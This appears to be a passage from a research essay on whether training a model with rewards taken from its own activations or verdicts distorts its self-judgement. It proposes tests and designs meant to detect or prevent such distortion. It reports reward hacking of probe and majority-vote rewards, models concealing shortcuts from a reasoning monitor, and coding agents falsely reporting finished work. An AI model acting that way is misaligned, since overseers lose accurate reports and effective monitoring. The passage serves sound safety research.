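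Representation drift can also occur as a side effect. The same weights produce the model's words and its activations, so an update that makes one kind of answer more likely may also change how the network represents harm in that answer. This change may improve or worsen the answer's score. If the score improves for some harmful answers, the next update reinforces them, so drift can increase the number of misjudged answers that training can reward.

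### Comparing answers within a group

Even a live readout that favours the model's own answers may have no effect on training if it favours them all equally. *Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a short proof that E[∇log π_θ(y)] = 0, which holds because a model's probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Adding a constant c to every reward therefore adds c · 0 = 0 to the selection term.

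Many current methods remove the constant explicitly. They have the model write several answers to the same prompt, and reinforce each answer according to its advantage over the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four answers whose true values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, where a higher value means a safer answer. The table shows their advantages under four readouts.

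| What the readout does | Scores | Advantages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores every answer accurately | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.30, 0.56, −0.56, −1.30 |
| Adds 0.3 to every answer | 1.2, 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.30, 0.56, −0.56, −1.30 |
| Halves every answer's distance from 1 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 | 1.30, 0.56, −0.56, −1.30 |
| Misreads only the last answer, as 0.8 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 | 1.07, 0.00, −1.60, 0.53 |

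The uniform bonus raises the group average by the same 0.3, so it cancels. Misreading only the worst answer moves it from −1.30 to +0.53, so training now reinforces it. This also lowers the values for the other answers, although the readout scored them correctly. Training no longer reinforces the second-best answer, and it discourages the third almost three times as strongly as before.

When a readout squeezes its output to between 0 and 1, a uniform shift in the activations changes the scores by slightly different amounts. For example, adding 1 before the squeezing step turns the four accurate scores into about 0.96, 0.86, 0.64 and 0.40. The advantages are then 1.13, 0.68, −0.35 and −1.46, which differ from those for the accurate scores but have the same order and signs.

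Leniency misleads training when it changes the order of the answers or their relative spacing. Being more lenient toward worse answers doesn't necessarily do either. For example, halving each score's distance from 1 raises the worst answer's score by 0.4 and the best answer's by only 0.05, but the advantages stay the same because the spread of the scores and the gaps between them both halve. The bias that Khullar and colleagues found in models' ratings of their own patches changes the order.

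An authorship signal could also make the bonus uneven if its strength varied from one answer to the next, as it seemed to when Llama wrote in character. If the bonus were proportional to the signal, the answers most typical of the model would gain the most, and training would favour typical answers over safe ones.

One misread answer doesn't necessarily ruin a training run. Suppose the four answers are the only possible ones, the model starts out giving each equally often, and the scores never change. If the readout scores the worst answer 0.8, training reinforces it at first. But as the best answer becomes more common, the average score rises above 0.8, and the worst answer then gradually disappears. If the readout scores the worst answer 0.95 instead, the first update still slightly improves the average true value, but the model eventually gives only the worst answer. Early improvement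 is therefore weak evidence that a readout is safe to train on.

A uniform bonus still matters when developers compare scores with a fixed threshold. If a system approves any answer that scores at least 0.5, two of the four answers pass with an accurate readout, and all four pass with a readout that adds 0.3. A uniform self-only distortion could therefore ruin a model as a monitor of its own work without affecting the training that compares its answers with one another.

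### Training on a model's own verdicts

Most experiments with rewards from inside a model have used the model's written verdicts rather than its activations. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them as a judge, and trains on the preferences that the scores imply. Over three rounds, the model improved at following instructions and judging answers. But the tests of its judging used answers written by people, so they didn't measure how accurately it judged its own.

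In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu and colleagues studied self-bias in models with fixed weights that repeatedly revised a text using their own feedback. Over the rounds, the models' scores for their own text rose further above its measured quality. Each revision tends to keep what the model scores highly, so the gap can grow without any change to the model's concepts.

A later approach replaces the verdict with a vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model writes several solutions to a problem, and each solution gets a reward if its final answer matches the most common one. The vote helps when the most common answer is more reliable than a single attempt. But if the model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, then with enough attempts the wrong answer nearly always wins, and solutions with the right answer get no reward. *Consistent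 Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then make it collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. After 846 training steps on science questions, the model gave the final answer 0 to two unrelated problems and earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. In one of the problems, it answered 0 after correctly calculating that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose.

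The model evidently still had the knowledge it needed to solve the problem. Its outputs had shifted toward answers that easily earned reward, which resembles learning misjudged answers more than distorting a concept. But the example makes the missing scoring term less reassuring. The vote also depends on the model's weights, and standard training ignores that dependence too. The reward still became useless, because making the winning answer more common changes the next vote.

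According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still disagree about when such training works. The paper cites work in which models collapsed, reinforced their own preferences, or lost correct answers when the majority answer was wrong. Some gains may come from sharpening what a model could already do, or from test questions in its training data.

There is still a good reason why training on a model's own judgements could help. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model compares pairs of answers using written principles, such as choosing the less harmful one, and then trains on its choices. *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why this works even though it adds no new information. According to Young, a model's activations encode more about human values than its ordinary writing reflects. Most text has little to do with values, so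 learning to predict text leaves the model's writing habits only weakly connected to those values. A written principle mentions harm explicitly, so the model draws on what it has encoded about harm when it compares answers.

Young represents this with directions in the space of activations. In a two-dimensional example, true safety is the direction (1, 0), and the model's writing follows (0.1, 0.995), which is almost unrelated to safety. A good principle activates (0.95, 0.31). Training adds this to the writing direction and gives (1.05, 1.305), so after rescaling to length 1, the safety component rises from 0.1 to about 0.63. A bad principle that activates (−0.8, 0.6) would instead change the safety component to −0.40, making the model prefer unsafe answers.

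For a small amount of training, Young derives the gain in safety as

gain ≈ λ · covariance(verdict, true safety)

Here λ is the strength of the training, and the covariance measures how much the model's verdicts and the true safety of its answers rise and fall together. The covariance is taken over answers the model itself writes. This matters for the objection because even perfect verdicts on other people's recipes add nothing to the gain if the model's verdicts on its own recipes are wrong. Adding a constant to every verdict leaves the covariance unchanged, which agrees with the result for uniform bonuses.

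For the four answers, the covariance is 0.0725 when the scores are accurate. If the readout misreads the last answer as 0.8, the covariance falls to 0.02. The average answer still gets safer in the first update, but the gain at the same λ is less than a third as large. Misreadings that made the covariance negative would make the model less safe from the start.

The theory assumes that a principle activates the same direction whoever wrote the answer, which the objection disputes. The theory also covers only one round of training, but in practice the trained model often becomes the judge for the next. Young warns that if training has changed which direction the principle activates, the verdicts could drift in harmful ways. Young leaves this case for future work and reports no experiments.

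### Readouts used as rewards

The most detailed account of a probe reward failing is *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford. The students trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, to solve number puzzles by combining three or four numbers, each used once, into an equation that reaches a target. A simple program can check whether each answer is correct, so the students could compare the probe's scores with the correct verdicts throughout training.

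Researchers first trained the model with rewards for correct answers and fitted a linear probe to its activations at the end of its reasoning. The probe was excellent at predicting whether a solution would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98. Choosing whichever of 16 solutions had the highest probe score raised accuracy by 12 percentage points. The researchers then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward.

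The probe's score and the true accuracy stayed close for about 30 steps. After 100 steps, the average score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, and accuracy had fallen from 0.57 to 0.32. In another run, starting from a model trained only on demonstrations, accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.17 while the score again reached 0.99. The probe was built from the first model's solutions and overrated the second model's solutions from the start.

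The model had learned to sound like a good solver. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven signs of orderly reasoning, including phrases such as "step by step" and "therefore". At least three of these signs appeared in 15% of solutions after ordinary reward training, and in every solution after the second probe-reward run. In the ordinary solutions, the signs correlated with correct answers (0.32), and the probe had apparently picked up on this. After training on the probe, the correlation was 0.03. In one puzzle with a target of 25, the model used all four numbers correctly but arrived at 84.

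The students explain the failure by saying that the model had "gradient access" to the probe, but no gradient passed through it. The probe read a copy of the model, which they reloaded from the latest checkpoint in each round, and its score entered the update as a plain number. They also compared each reward with the average of the others in its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (G − 1)

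where G is the number of answers in the group. A uniform bonus would have cancelled here as well. The selection term alone was therefore enough to turn a nearly perfect predictor into a bad reward. An AUROC of 0.98 leaves about 2 in 100 pairs in the wrong order, and training found more and more answers of the kind that the probe overrated.

Most of this failure seems to come from the model learning to write answers that the probe misjudged. The probe would probably also have misjudged a wrong solution that someone else wrote in the same orderly style. But drift could have contributed, because the reloaded copy carried over any changes in the model's activations. The students don't report scoring the final solutions with the original model, which would have separated the two explanations.

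Yeung and Ramaswamy looked for a change inside the network. Before the training on the probe, pushing the activations along the probe's direction affected accuracy no more than pushing them in a random direction. Afterwards, at one of three strengths, accuracy was 8 percentage points higher than with a random push. They conclude that training had partly connected this direction to the model's behaviour. But with only about a hundred test cases, 8 points could easily be chance, and at twice that strength accuracy was 5 points lower than with a random push.

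The collapse also depended on the probe being the only reward. Accuracy did not collapse when the students multiplied the probe's score by the checking program's score, which was at most 0.1 for a wrong answer. They ran the reward experiments on only one model, with 0.5 billion parameters, so larger models may not collapse at the same speed.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, reports a more favourable result from training Gemma-3-12B to correct false statements in its own answers. One pair of probes found factual claims in an answer and estimated whether each was false. In a separate context, the model then kept, retracted or corrected each suspect claim, and another pair of probes scored how well it did this. The researchers fitted the probes to labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web to check claims.

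The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model and kept its performance on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those 58 points came from training the model to make fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing an answer, which also improved the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the probes continuing to monitor the model while it was in use.

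The design avoided several of the problems in the student project. The reward probes were frozen readouts, and the researchers multiplied the probes' scores by ratings for whether a correction was readable and on topic. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), which trains several agents to answer from retrieved documents, also freezes its internal critic to keep the critic's calibration the same. These results are encouraging for frozen readouts, but they don't show how a readout that isn't frozen would change under the same reward.

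Wong and colleagues saw drift under a probe penalty, but drift is sometimes small when the reward doesn't include a readout. In the number puzzle, Yeung and Ramaswamy took a probe from before ordinary reward training and tested it on the model afterwards. It reached an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.982 for a probe fitted to the new activations. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, compared two models that other researchers had trained from the same base model with different reward methods. In each, they found the neurons that best predicted whether the model would solve a problem. The two sets overlapped much more than expected by chance, so reward training had at least not moved this information to entirely different neurons.

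Both results concern how a model represents its chances of success on its own problems. Ordinary reward training doesn't reward the model for overestimating those chances, whereas a reward for a high readout does. The student project is closer to the second case, but its probe came from the model's own solutions, so its failure can't show whether the model would still have recognised that someone else's solution was wrong.

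Drift against a probe is real, but nobody knows whether it stays within the model's own outputs, as the objection predicts. Finding out would require training a model on a readout, then testing the concept on both the model's own outputs and comparable text by others. No study seems to have published this comparison. Yeung and Ramaswamy followed their probe only on the model's own solutions, and Wehner and Fritz tested their new toxicity probes on the model's own replies. Zhao and colleagues did test a concept on other people's text, but without a reward based on a readout.

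### A penalty on what a model says about its own shortcuts

Google has reported an accidental experiment on a related question, whether training can change what a model writes about its own behavior without improving the behavior. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. No production model came from the run.

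According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the model's solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

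The selection term is enough to explain this result. Reasoning that mentioned a shortcut received less reward than reasoning that led to the same shortcut without mentioning it, so reasoning that left it out became more common. This process didn't involve a readout of the activations, and the model may have represented its shortcuts as clearly as before. Or it may have stopped representing them as shortcuts, which would be closer to the distortion the objection describes. Counting words in the reasoning can't distinguish these possibilities, and the figures don't show how the model would have described the same shortcut in someone else's work.

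Google responded by keeping this kind of pressure out of training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes a passage of the report in which the company says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, so that the model's reasoning remains useful for finding misbehaviour.

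## Whether the need to check one's own work keeps self-judgement accurate

The best reply to the objection is to dispute its last premise, that no other pressure keeps a model's judgement of its own outputs accurate. If an AI agent wrongly decides that its program works, it will stop, fail the tests and get no reward, so training on such tasks rewards accurate self-judgement.

Standard training methods can also make self-judgement more accurate. An agent's verdict on its patch usually appears in its own text and affects what it does next, so training makes accurate verdicts more common if they lead to higher rewards.

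Self-evaluation is also no longer rare. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten command-line agents and found that they checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", which appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. These phrases show how often a model checks its work, but they don't measure how well it does so.

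### Errors in the user's turn and in the model's own

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error in their own turn as readily as the same error in a user's message. In one condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer. In the other, the wrong answer was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The errors ranged from trivial slips, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui defines the blind spot as

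blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

A model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. One word can't supply missing knowledge, so the models must already have been able to find most of these errors. The reduction also suggests that they hadn't judged the errors to be correct. If their concept of correctness were distorted for their own text, they would presumably still have misjudged the errors after "Wait". More likely, they hadn't started to check. A new turn prompts a model to respond to what the user wrote, but a model in the middle of its own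 answer has to interrupt itself to check it.

Models trained by reinforcement learning did much better. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered correctly in 91% of cases, compared with 57% for the related chat model DeepSeek-V3. With "Wait" added, V3 reached 90%. Many reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some corrected errors in their own turn slightly more often than errors in the user's. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary instruction data contain hardly any examples of an author noticing and correcting a mistake. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces containing such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

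This supports the reply, but a further result limits it. Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage using the same weights, reached the right answer in 89% of cases with reasoning and in under 5% without it. Its ability to correct itself evidently didn't carry over from one mode to the other. Training an agent to check its work while reasoning may therefore do little to improve its judgement of answers it writes without reasoning.

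Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two smaller models that separates errors in the model's turn from errors in the user's. Shifting the activations towards the user's side made the models correct more of their own errors, including on problems that Tsui hadn't used to find the direction. So a signal about whose turn it is can affect whether a model corrects a mistake, much as the authorship direction in Llama-3-8B affected later claims of authorship. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

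The 64.5% figure comes from deliberately inserted errors, and it overstates the effect, in normal use, of an error being in the model's own turn. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. They missed the rest whether the errors were presented as their own or a user's, either because they lacked the knowledge or because they repeated the mistake. This agrees with the finding by Roytburg and colleagues that most apparent self-preference disappears after controlling for the judge's difficulty with the question.

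### Better solvers are not always better checkers

The reply assumes that rewarding a model for solving problems also teaches it to judge its solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one version of each model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. Training the models to solve problems improved their solutions but did not correspondingly improve how accurately they judged them.

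Training models to judge their own solutions worked much better, even when they judged another model's solutions. The smallest model judged another model's solutions correctly 46% of the time both before and after training to solve problems, but 62% after training to judge its own. It also became slightly better at solving problems than the version trained to solve them. Chen and colleagues gave the models equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to judge, so a model that approved everything would have been right only half the time. In ordinary training, though, a model that solves most problems can approve all its answers and usually be right.

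Lu and colleagues measured how much it helps to keep sampling answers until a model accepts one. If a model solves 60% of problems, and 75% of the answers it accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Across 37 models and nine sets of tasks, the gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when an unrelated model checked them. Stronger solvers also accepted their own wrong answers more often. Reasoning models may already have caught their easier mistakes while solving the problem, so the mistakes left for a second check would be ones they can't detect.

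Other comparisons are also hard to interpret. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had given the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. But the same false belief could have led a model both to give a wrong answer and to accept it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own mathematics. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's work, so those errors may have been harder to find.

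The results for command-line agents are closer to the kind of work the reply is about. Luo and colleagues replayed each agent's work up to its first complete solution and tested that solution with the official grader. The agents detected only 61% of the wrong solutions, and when they found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. Their warnings were much more reliable, since 93% of the solutions they flagged were wrong.

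Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the task, so checking and repairing work increases the reward. That is evidence of pressure towards accurate self-judgement. But even for correctness, where the pressure should be strongest, the agents still missed many errors after training. They checked only their own solutions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have judged other agents' work more accurately.

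Luo and colleagues then trained smaller agents on demonstrations in which a stronger model took over a finished attempt, checked it and repaired it. The smallest agent solved 33% of tasks after learning from checks of its own attempts, and 29% after learning from checks of the stronger model's. The difference is modest and comes from three runs of each, but it suggests that learning to check another model's work doesn't fully substitute for learning to check one's own.

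### What kept a model's grading of its own proofs honest

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has directly trained a model to judge its own mathematical proofs, which are harder to grade than numerical answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate grader easily found flaws.

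They first trained the separate grader. Mathematicians scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatal flaws, and the grader earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs. But the grader could give the right score while inventing errors to justify it, so they trained another checker to assess whether the errors were real and justified the score. After they added this checker's assessment to the grader's reward, the average quality of the grader's analyses, as rated by the checker, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before.

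The proof writer then had to follow each proof with an analysis and score of its own. If the response had the required format, its reward was

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

Here s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's score for the same proof, and m is the quality of the writer's analysis. The table gives the reward if the analysis gets full marks (m = 1).

| Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
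| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

An accurate self-score gets a higher reward than an inflated one, whatever the quality of the proof. The writer's score for its own proof raises the reward only if it agrees with the grader's. If s′ were itself the reward, the writer would do best to give every proof a 1. A model whose reward comes from its own concept is in that position.

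The self-scores became accurate enough to be useful. When Shao and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 32 times and selected the proof it had scored highest, the selected proofs were significantly better than average. On problems it couldn't fully solve, the model typically identified the real flaws in its proofs. With a much larger search, in which it wrote and checked many proofs, human experts gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

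The grader wasn't fully independent, because the proof writer began as a copy of it and later graders inherited abilities from the writer. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' scores. The system produced each label by analysing the proof many times and running further checks to confirm any errors it found. These labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks. So closely related models can keep a model's self-judgement accurate, at least when they judge in a separate context, start from expert labels, and assess something as definite as a gap in a proof.

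These results refute the premise for correctness, provided that developers train for it. But the self-grading stayed accurate because of a judgement from outside the model's self-assessment, and such a judgement is harder to obtain for harm or honesty.

### A patch that passes and a summary that misleads

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a login error that appears on the website and in the phone app. The agent fixes the error only on the website. Its reward is 1 if a hidden set of tests passes and 0 otherwise, and the tests cover only the website. The agent then writes a summary for the user, which could say that the app still needs work or claim that the error is gone.

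The agent needs to judge correctly whether its patch passes the tests. If it judges a broken patch to be working, the reward is 0. If it notices the problem, it can try to repair the patch, and the command-line agents succeeded in about half of such cases. Misjudging a broken patch therefore lowers the expected reward by roughly 0.5.

Misjudging the summary costs nothing. The table shows four attempts at the task, with advantages calculated as before.

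| Patch | Summary | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | Accurate | 1 | 1 |
| Passes | Misleading | 1 | 1 |
| Fails | Accurate | 0 | −1 |
| Fails | Misleading | 0 | −1 |

Training equally reinforces the successful attempt with an accurate summary and the one with a misleading summary, so it doesn't teach the agent to recognise misleading summaries. If a judge model adds 0.1 to the reward for the misleading summary because it sounds confident, that attempt has an advantage of about 1.09, compared with 0.90 for the accurate one, and training then favours misleading summaries.

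Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In another case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed the changes to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request hadn't changed.

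Much of the burden fell on users. In 286 cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user. A reward based only on tests doesn't account for this burden. Developers could train on users' complaints, but users complain only about the false claims they notice.

An agent can make a false report without having a distorted concept of honesty. The agent that reported "Done" may have believed it. Yang and colleagues also count claims that go beyond the evidence, which an agent may make because it never checked. Their figures measure how often reports mislead, but not whether the agents would have judged the same reports more strictly if another agent had written them.

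Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for trends in 20,574 real coding sessions. Agents misreported their work in 23% of the problems that users objected to. This share rose over time, while the share involving faulty code fell. Tang, Chen and colleagues suggest that rewards may favour working code over honest reports, which are harder to measure. The trend is weak evidence for this, because problems of all kinds became less frequent overall, and the rise in the share of misreporting wasn't statistically significant within either of the two main types of coding tool.

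An experiment gives clearer evidence that rewards for results can leave other conduct unchanged. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained agents on administration and customer-service tasks with rules that could be broken without affecting success, such as not repeating a request that someone had just refused. Agents rewarded only for success learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. When an automatic checker penalised each violation, the violations almost disappeared and success stayed high.

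The same experiment also shows that developers can extend the pressure to any conduct they can check. They could do this for some kinds of honesty, for instance by checking an agent's claim that it ran the tests against a log. It is much harder to tell from a log whether an answer manipulated a lonely user or treated a job applicant unfairly. People also disagree about such cases, so labels for them would be less reliable than test results.

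### Whether accuracy on one concept protects another

The reply could still work if a distorted concept of harm also damaged the model's concept of correctness, which its tasks do require. The toy model can represent this. Let τ be the fraction of a distortion in harm that spreads to correctness, and let c measure how much a distorted concept of correctness lowers the reward for tasks. If the cost again grows with the square of the distortion, and no other protection applies,

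d* = g / (cτ²)

If g is still 0.01 and c is 0.1, the distortion is 0.1 when τ is 1, 0.4 when τ is 0.5, and complete when τ is below about 0.32. So the need to write working code protects the concept of harm only if the two concepts are quite closely linked.

The most relevant evidence comes from probes for truth and honesty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B on true and false statements of five kinds, including facts, logic and ethics. A probe fitted on one kind worked well on the others, but these probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. For probes fitted on factual and similar statements, the AUROC was 0.74 before the model's post-training and 0.62 after.

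This resembles the misleading summary. The model represents facts accurately, but that representation barely responds when the model's own answer misleads a user. The fact that the model wrote the answer doesn't seem to fully explain this, because some of the probes worked on other lies that models had written themselves.

Some evidence also supports a closer link. A probe that Ying and colleagues fitted on all the kinds together detected each kind well, so the model does have a general direction for truthfulness. But steering along this direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind increased its confidence in correct answers. The model may therefore make little use of the general direction, in which case damaging it would reduce reward only slightly.

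Accuracy doesn't always carry over, even between checkable tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most probes trained to detect correct answers on one task failed on others. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe fitted on one set of questions performed close to chance on others, but did better when fitted on several sets together. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a model's confidence was a much weaker guide to its own errors in language inference than in trivia.

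Probes don't measure τ directly. Two concepts could have unrelated directions and still depend on the same earlier steps in the network, so training that damaged one could also damage the other. A probe can also fail on a new task because researchers fitted it too narrowly.

The habit of checking seems to carry over from one kind of task to another. More than 98% of the reasoning traces that Tsui used for fine-tuning had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting its own mathematical errors. An agent that learns to check its code may therefore reread its summary too. But rereading won't help if the agent's concept of a misleading summary has become too narrow.

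Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models trained on mathematics or code still recognised harmful requests 95–99% of the time when asked, but could come to represent them as less harmful while reasoning. This is fairly close to the objection's prediction, except that the models judged users' requests rather than their own answers. None of these experiments trained a model to check its own code and then measured how it judged harm in its own answers, so the size of τ is unknown.

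## Tests and training designs that would expose or prevent the distortion

A fairly simple experiment could show whether using a readout in the reward distorts a model's judgement of its own outputs. Developers would need independently labelled outputs, such as medical advice that doctors have marked as safe or dangerous. They would show the model each piece of advice twice, once in the assistant's turn as its own answer and once in a new conversation as something a stranger wrote. Each time, they would record the readout's score and the model's written verdict. They would run the full test before and after reward training.

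### A paired test

The result that matters is the change in the gap between the two error rates. Suppose the readout gets these shares of the labels wrong:

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presented as someone else's | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Presented as the model's own | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Gap | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The gap has grown by 0.22. A developer who tested only other people's text would find an error rate of 0.05 both times and conclude that the concept had survived. But a rise in error on the model's own outputs doesn't by itself show that the distortion is limited to self-evaluation. If training had damaged the concept everywhere, the error rates afterwards might be 0.27 on other people's text and 0.30 on the model's own, and the gap would still be 0.03.

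If each of the four error rates is based on 200 outputs, chance alone could shift the measured change in the gap by about 0.09 either way, so a change of 0.22 would be clear but one of 0.05 wouldn't. Collecting a few hundred labels is practical even for harm, but labelling every output in a training run would defeat the purpose of using the model's own concept. Developers should also count dangerous advice that passes as safe separately from safe advice that gets flagged, because rewarding low harm scores doesn't encourage false alarms.

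The trained model has to write new answers for the second round, because training changes how a model writes and it may no longer treat its old answers as its own. Khullar and colleagues found leniency mainly towards actions that a model had just produced, and a fixed set of examples would have missed most of it. The new answers may be harder to judge than the old ones, but each appears in both presentations, so most of that difference cancels out in the gap between the two.

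The model might recognise its own style even when its answer is presented as a stranger's. A distortion that depended on style would then raise both error rates without changing the gap between them, which would look like general damage. To tell the two apart, developers could add comparable advice from other writers and present it both as the model's own and as a stranger's. If the model misjudges its own advice either way but judges the other writers' advice accurately, the distortion depends on who wrote the advice.

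Recording both the readout and the verdict helps to identify what has gone wrong:

| Readout on own outputs | Verdict on own outputs | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate | As accurate as before | The readout has lost the concept |
| As accurate as before | Less accurate | The verdict no longer reflects what the model represents |
| Less accurate | Less accurate | Self-only distortion, or two separate failures |

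When both have become less accurate, developers could fit a new probe to some of the labelled outputs and test it on the rest. If the new probe detects the harm easily, the model probably still encodes it, but a flexible enough probe might instead infer the harm from facts about doses that the model no longer combines.

The test should also measure how well the readout ranks outputs, because a fixed cutoff can fail while the ranking stays accurate. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when rewards for checkable answers teach a model to bluff, used a probe whose positive scores meant that a problem's answer could be derived. In ten runs that collapsed, the probe's average score on underivable problems was between +2 and +13, so a typical one now counted as derivable. But derivable problems scored +22 to +27, and the AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99. The probe scored each problem before the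 model answered it, so this drift affected more than the model's judgement of its own text.

Developers would also need a comparison run that uses the same tasks but a reward from outside the model, because ordinary reward training may also make a model more lenient towards itself.

### Scoring outputs with a frozen copy

A frozen readout takes its scores from an earlier copy of the model, so changes in the trained model's activations cannot directly raise the reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses this arrangement to train a model that writes practice tasks, with a reward that depends only on the text of each task and the unchanging copy. The reward gradient keeps only one of its two parts, the selection of answers. Reward training still acts on the model's own outputs, but it no longer directly favors distorting the concept that scores them.

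Goodfire's work on Gemma-3-12B is the fullest test of the design. Prasad and colleagues reduced false claims by 58%, mostly through corrections. That result depended on having the model write 32 possible corrections for each suspect claim and using the probes to choose one. When they left the corrections out of the answer in progress, the reduction was 31%, about the same as with the untrained model when they monitored it and inserted corrections.

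They then looked for signs that the model had learned to fool the probes. Running the reward probes on the trained model's activations instead of the copy's made almost no difference to how often the chosen corrections succeeded. This is good evidence that the probes still worked on the trained model, at least for the kind of output they had rewarded. The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

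Computing the probe scores cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini check the claims with web searches would have cost about $344,000. When the researchers chose among 256 corrections by probe score, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when they used Gemma's own ratings out of 10. Gemma's activations evidently contained better information about the quality of its corrections than its written ratings did.

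But a frozen copy also keeps its mistakes. The monitoring probes caught only 56% of the false claims in the trained model's answers. The trained model starts out identical to the copy, so if the copy is lenient towards text like its own, that leniency affects the reward from the first step. Training can then favour the answers that the copy misjudges, as it did with the orderly but wrong solutions to the number puzzles.

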